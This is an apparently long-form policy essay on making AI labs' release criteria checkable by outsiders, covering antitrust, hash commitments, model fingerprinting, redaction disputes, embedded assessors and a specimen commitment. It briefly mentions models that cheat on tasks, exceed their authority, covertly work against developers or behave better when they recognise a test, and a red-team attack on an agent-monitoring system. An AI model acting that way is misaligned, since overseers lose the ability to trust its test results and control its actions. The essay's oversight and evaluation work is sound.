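An agreement between AI labs to hold back risky models could break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers told the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The court rejected the argument, holding that competitors can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An important difference is that AI labs would be holding back a risky product rather than safety technology,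 but both carmaker cases show that authorities expect rivals to compete on the pace of technical progress.

Labs face much less antitrust risk in agreeing on how to test models than in agreeing on when to release them. Courts judge industry standards by weighing their benefits against their effect on competition, and a shared method for measuring whether a model exceeds its authority leaves each lab free to compete. OpenAI's proposal for a common limit on perplexity is closer to an agreement the law forbids, because it would cap how good a product any participant could develop.

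Labs could ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. The department would say whether it intended to challenge the plan, but private parties could still sue for three times their losses. Informal approval from the White House wouldn't protect the labs either, since the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' acquiescence doesn't make a restraint of trade lawful. A statute would protect them. If Congress required every lab to wait 90 days, the labs would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves, and they are free to lobby together for such a statute.

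## How outsiders could check that criteria were kept

A law or contract can penalize a lab for breaking its release criteria only if somebody can find out that it did. To check, outsiders must answer four questions, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Was the criterion fixed before the result? | A dated copy that the lab cannot alter |
| Was the released model the one tested? | Matching fingerprints of the model files, and a list of settings and safeguards |
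| Was the test run as described? | Full records, questions the lab had never seen, and an outsider's repeat of some runs |
| Did the decision follow from the result? | The score, the criterion and the reasons for any exception, published together |

Outsiders need good answers to all of these questions, because a lab could fix its criterion early, run an honest test and publish the score, then release a different version of the model from the one it tested.

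Outsiders can more easily check whether a lab kept its criterion than whether its model is safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. She is writing about the danger that people lose control of AI, which nobody has a settled way to measure. Her argument favours narrow criteria, because an assessor can confirm, for example, that a model exceeded its authority in 20 of 3,000 tasks, but not that it will stay under control.

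### Was the criterion fixed before the result?

If a criterion is public, outsiders only need a dated copy kept by someone other than the lab, such as a regulator or a web archive. A test that must stay secret is harder to check, because the lab must prove that it wrote the test by a certain date without showing it to anyone. It can do this by publishing the test's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a standard program computes from a file.

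1. The lab puts the questions, the scoring rules and the pass mark in one file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same characters, and changing one comma gives completely different ones.
3. Before training begins, the lab publishes the 64 characters in a dated public register.
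4. It tests the finished model and announces the result.
5. It publishes the file. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the registered one.

SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash. The random number in the file stops people from guessing the rest of its contents. If the file contained only a whole-number pass mark between 0% and 100%, a rival could hash all 101 versions in less than a second and find the match.

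A matching hash doesn't prove that the lab registered only one file. Suppose a lab registers six, with pass marks of 70%, 75%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%. Its model scores 83%, so it opens the file with the 80% mark and keeps quiet about the rest. Hashes look like random characters, so nobody can tell that the other five concerned the same model. The register therefore has to name the model each entry is for, and a commitment should count only if it is the only entry for that model. The lab also needs a deadline for opening the file, and missing it should count as failing the test. Otherwise the lab could keep the file closed whenever the model fell short.

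The date of a hash also doesn't show what the lab already knew. If the lab had tried the questions on an early version of the model, it could have picked a pass mark that the final version was sure to reach. Registering the file before pretraining starts prevents this, but someone then has to confirm when pretraining started.

Opening the file spoils the questions for later models, which can train on them. To avoid revealing every question, the lab can hash each one separately and register a single hash of the list of hashes. An auditor later picks 30 of the 500 questions at random and asks to see only those. If the lab had secretly replaced 50 of the 500, the auditor would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one replacement.

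### Was the released model the one tested?

Outside testers often start work before the model is finished. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests on early checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) since the launch of GPT-4. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), it said outside assessors of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Early checkpoints give testers more time, but customers never use them, and the final candidate, which is the right model to test, may arrive late. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports METR's complaint that it had less time with o3 than with earlier models. Labs could provide an early checkpoint for the long tests and the final candidate for a shorter round to confirm the results.

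An assessor inside the lab can also hash the file of model weights on the day of the test and compare the result with the hash of the file that the production servers load. This works only if the lab tests the exact file it will release, because labs often round a model's weights to run it more cheaply, which changes the hash completely even if the model behaves almost the same. The weights file also doesn't include the filters and instructions around a model, which are what separate Claude Fable 5.1 from Claude Mythos 5.1, so the assessor needs a list of every such component.

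People without special access can do part of this check. A tester with an ordinary customer account could repeat some of the tasks in the week after launch and again after each update. If the released model exceeded its authority much more often than the tested one, the lab would have to explain the difference.

### Was the test run as described?

A lab has less opportunity to train on test questions when a third party writes and keeps them, but outsiders still need to know who has seen them. Epoch AI disclosed in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and could see most of its problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI held back. An assessor can compare a model's scores on the two sets. If a model scored 80% on the problems its developer had seen and 60% on equally hard ones the developer hadn't seen, the 60% would be the better estimate of its ability.

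Secret questions also become less secret with use. A third party testing a model that only the lab can run has to send its questions to the lab's servers, which may record them. The lab can promise to delete the records, or the third party can use new questions each time, which costs more but doesn't require trusting the lab to delete anything.

An outside assessor can expose errors and selective reporting by repeating some of the lab's runs. Suppose a lab reports 40 violations in 1,000 tasks, and the assessor repeats 300 of those tasks and finds 30. The assessor's rate is 10%, compared with the lab's 4%, and sampling error would very rarely produce a gap that large. The assessor should also score the runs independently, because if the lab's grader is faulty, reusing it would reproduce its mistakes.

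Only the lab knows some facts about a test, such as whether it trained the model on similar tasks. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. According to Sato, a METR staff member, the redactions from the published evaluation covered the checklist's specific language, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report, and none of them affected METR's conclusions. Readers could therefore learn that the assurances had satisfied METR, but not exactly what OpenAI had promised.

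Outsiders have to trust a lab more when it measures a figure on its own private data. OpenAI measures its log-perplexity scores on its internal code, and Infocom relays TechCrunch's observation that third parties can't verify them. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used the same files for every model, whether some of those files had ended up in the training data, or whether OpenAI left a model off the chart. Microsoft could run the test on MAI-2 Base only because OpenAI gave permission.

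A neutral assessor could check for leaked data without publishing any of the code. The assessor would measure each model's loss on the original snapshot and on similar code that OpenAI's engineers wrote after the model's training ended. A model that memorized parts of the snapshot would do noticeably worse on the newer code.

### Did the decision follow from the result?

Anyone can compare a published score with a published pass mark. When the decision depends on an argument instead, an outsider needs to see the evidence for that argument. METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's arguments about the danger that its models could automate AI research.

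Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low. In its original review, published in May, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this material through other projects, but ordinary readers had only Anthropic's summary.

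The August report came closer to a numerical threshold. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2 and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

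METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". An outsider with only the public report would have concluded that the models were below the threshold, but the private report left that uncertain.

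The dispute also shows that the criterion needs a rule for estimates close to the threshold. Anthropic could treat the threshold as crossed when the central estimate reaches it, or when the uncertainty range includes it. An estimate of 1.97 with a range from 1.5 to 2.5 would not cross the threshold under the first rule but would under the second.

#### What Anthropic redacted

METR published a broader study of Anthropic's progress on the same day, November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews. The opening notice of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence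 METR had found most informative. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears directly on whether progress will keep accelerating.

METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but warned that the public would still have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speedup would help competitors and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

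Commercial sensitivity is a reasonable ground for hiding a training method, but a weaker one for hiding a score that decides whether a lab has met its own criterion. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom Zvi quotes, suspects that the unredacted report includes Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's perplexity figures, though he has no inside information. He argues that such numbers can't be very sensitive commercially, because OpenAI published its own. A lab can avoid this dispute by listing in its commitment, beforehand, the results it may not redact.

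### Assessors inside the labs

Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026 that a team from METR had begun working inside the company with access like an employee's. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

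Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR is in the highest tier. SecureBio, which reviews the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest, where organizations need approval to publish.

These terms are better than those METR had earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

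OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Depending on the assessment, they may receive resources including model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi collects the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
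| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run; a second assessment awaits agreement on scope |
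| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the most explicit about disputes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only after establishing it independently or obtaining a formal attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* adds that OpenAI may limit Apollo's access for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons. Apollo's remedy in each of these disputes is to tell the public that something is missing.

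Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes of the assessments are very narrow, that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved beforehand (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

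Outsiders with narrow access can still find problems. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and METR's *Updates* reports that they found new vulnerabilities. But Zvi observes that none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The follow-up Transluce plans for early 2027 comes closest, because it would cover how test results inform decisions about release.

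#### Can an assessor stop a release?

These agreements give assessors the right to obtain information and, within limits, to publish, but OpenAI and Anthropic still decide which models to release. An assessor who finds that a lab broke a criterion can embarrass the lab or alert people with more power, such as a state attorney general or the committee of OpenAI's board that can halt a release.

Even a highly critical report may come too late to affect a release. Apollo's assessment will take four months, longer than the gap between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. To check a release criterion, the assessor needs to give a short verdict before launch and can publish the full report afterwards.

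### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks. But those examiners work for a regulator, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors. Some critics quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* see the same conflict of interest as in accounting, where companies hire their own auditors.

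Esther Duflo and three other economists tested the effect of such a conflict in a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the factories also cut their pollution. The economists made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most, but people assessing AI labs could work under all of them.

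Aviation offers evidence about employees who check their own company's product. American regulators let some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft designs on the government's behalf. After two crashes of the 737 Max killed 346 people, a US House committee published figures from a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

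METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because it takes no payment from labs. It relies on donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. But labs give it free use of their models and, more importantly, access to unreleased ones. METR's *Featured Research* lists 15 model evaluations since 2023. Only three had no company involvement, and all three were of DeepSeek or Qwen models, which anyone can download. To evaluate an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic, METR needs the company's consent, so each company could punish a harsh report by refusing the next request.

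Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR staff on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, less clearly meets the independence rule, because the two companies have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI has a similar difficulty with Goodfire, which it reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, which is a point in its favour, but Zvi thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work.

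#### Employees who report a breach

An assessor sees only what the lab provides, so employees may be the only people who know that a test was repeated until the model passed. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. It also bars them from retaliating against employees who make such reports, but only if their job is to assess or manage the most serious safety incidents. An engineer on a product team may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. Breaking a voluntary promise may not be illegal, so that law may not protect an employee who reports it.

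OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its investigation of the July incident. As Zvi understands it, the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information with outside collaborators. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified but expects them to discourage others from talking to assessors. All three researchers argue that the new assessments make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. They have a grievance, but they also know how such collaborations work in practice. A commitment could reduce the risk to staff by stating that anyone may give the assessor any information about whether the lab kept its criterion.

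### A specimen commitment

The following text is for an imaginary lab, Halden, and its next model.

| Clause | Release commitment for Halden 5, published April 1, 2027 |
|---|---|
| Model | This covers every model from the pretraining run that starts on May 1, 2027, under any name, with the safeguards that customers will get. Any later change to the weights or safeguards requires a new test. |
| Measure | The number of tasks in which the model exceeds its authorization. Cheating on a task counts as a violation. |
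| Test version | Scope Test 1.0 has 3,000 different tasks, each run once at the highest effort setting on sale. The assessor writes and keeps the tasks, and registers one hash of the test today. |
| Threshold | The model passes with 20 violations or fewer. An invalid test is a fail. Halden may try once more, after retraining, on 3,000 new tasks. |
| Assessor | An outside body picks the assessor by lot from three qualified nonprofits and pays it a fixed fee from a trust. The assessor publishes the number of violations before release, without Halden's approval. Any employee may speak to it. |
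| Override | Halden may release a failed model only if a second nonprofit from the list finds in writing that the test was faulty. Halden publishes the score, the finding and the responsible executive's name 14 days before release. |
| Penalty | If Halden releases the model without a pass or an override, it refunds all fees for the model until it has one. This term is part of every customer contract. |
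| Amendments | Any change applies only to models from a later pretraining run. |

The pass mark allows for sampling error. A model that violates its limits in 1% of tasks would average 30 violations and pass only about 3.5% of the time, or about 7% counting the second attempt, if retraining didn't help. A model that violates them in 0.5% of tasks would pass on the first attempt about 92% of the time.

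| Question | How an outsider would check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Was the criterion fixed before the result? | Compare the dated text and the single registered hash with the start of pretraining | Halden could start training early, unless the assessor can see its computing records |
| Was the released model the one tested? | The assessor compares file hashes on the production servers and repeats 300 tasks from a customer account | Halden could change the model between checks |
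| Was the test run as described? | The assessor runs the test and keeps the records | The model may recognize the test and behave better than usual |
| Did the decision follow from the result? | Compare the published count with 20 and look for an override notice | Halden could use a failed model internally, which the commitment doesn't cover |

The hash prevents both the lab and the assessor from changing the test after seeing the model's results. The refund is also easier to defend in court than a huge fixed sum, because customers would recover no more than they had paid.

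The refund is still the weakest clause. If the model brought in $9 million a day, a 30-day breach would cost Halden $270 million in refunds. But customers who expected their money back might use the model more, and Halden might accept the loss to win them from a rival. For the most serious dangers, Halden could configure its production servers to load only model files that the assessor has digitally signed. Its engineers could remove that restriction, but they would have to do so deliberately, and any of them could tell the assessor.
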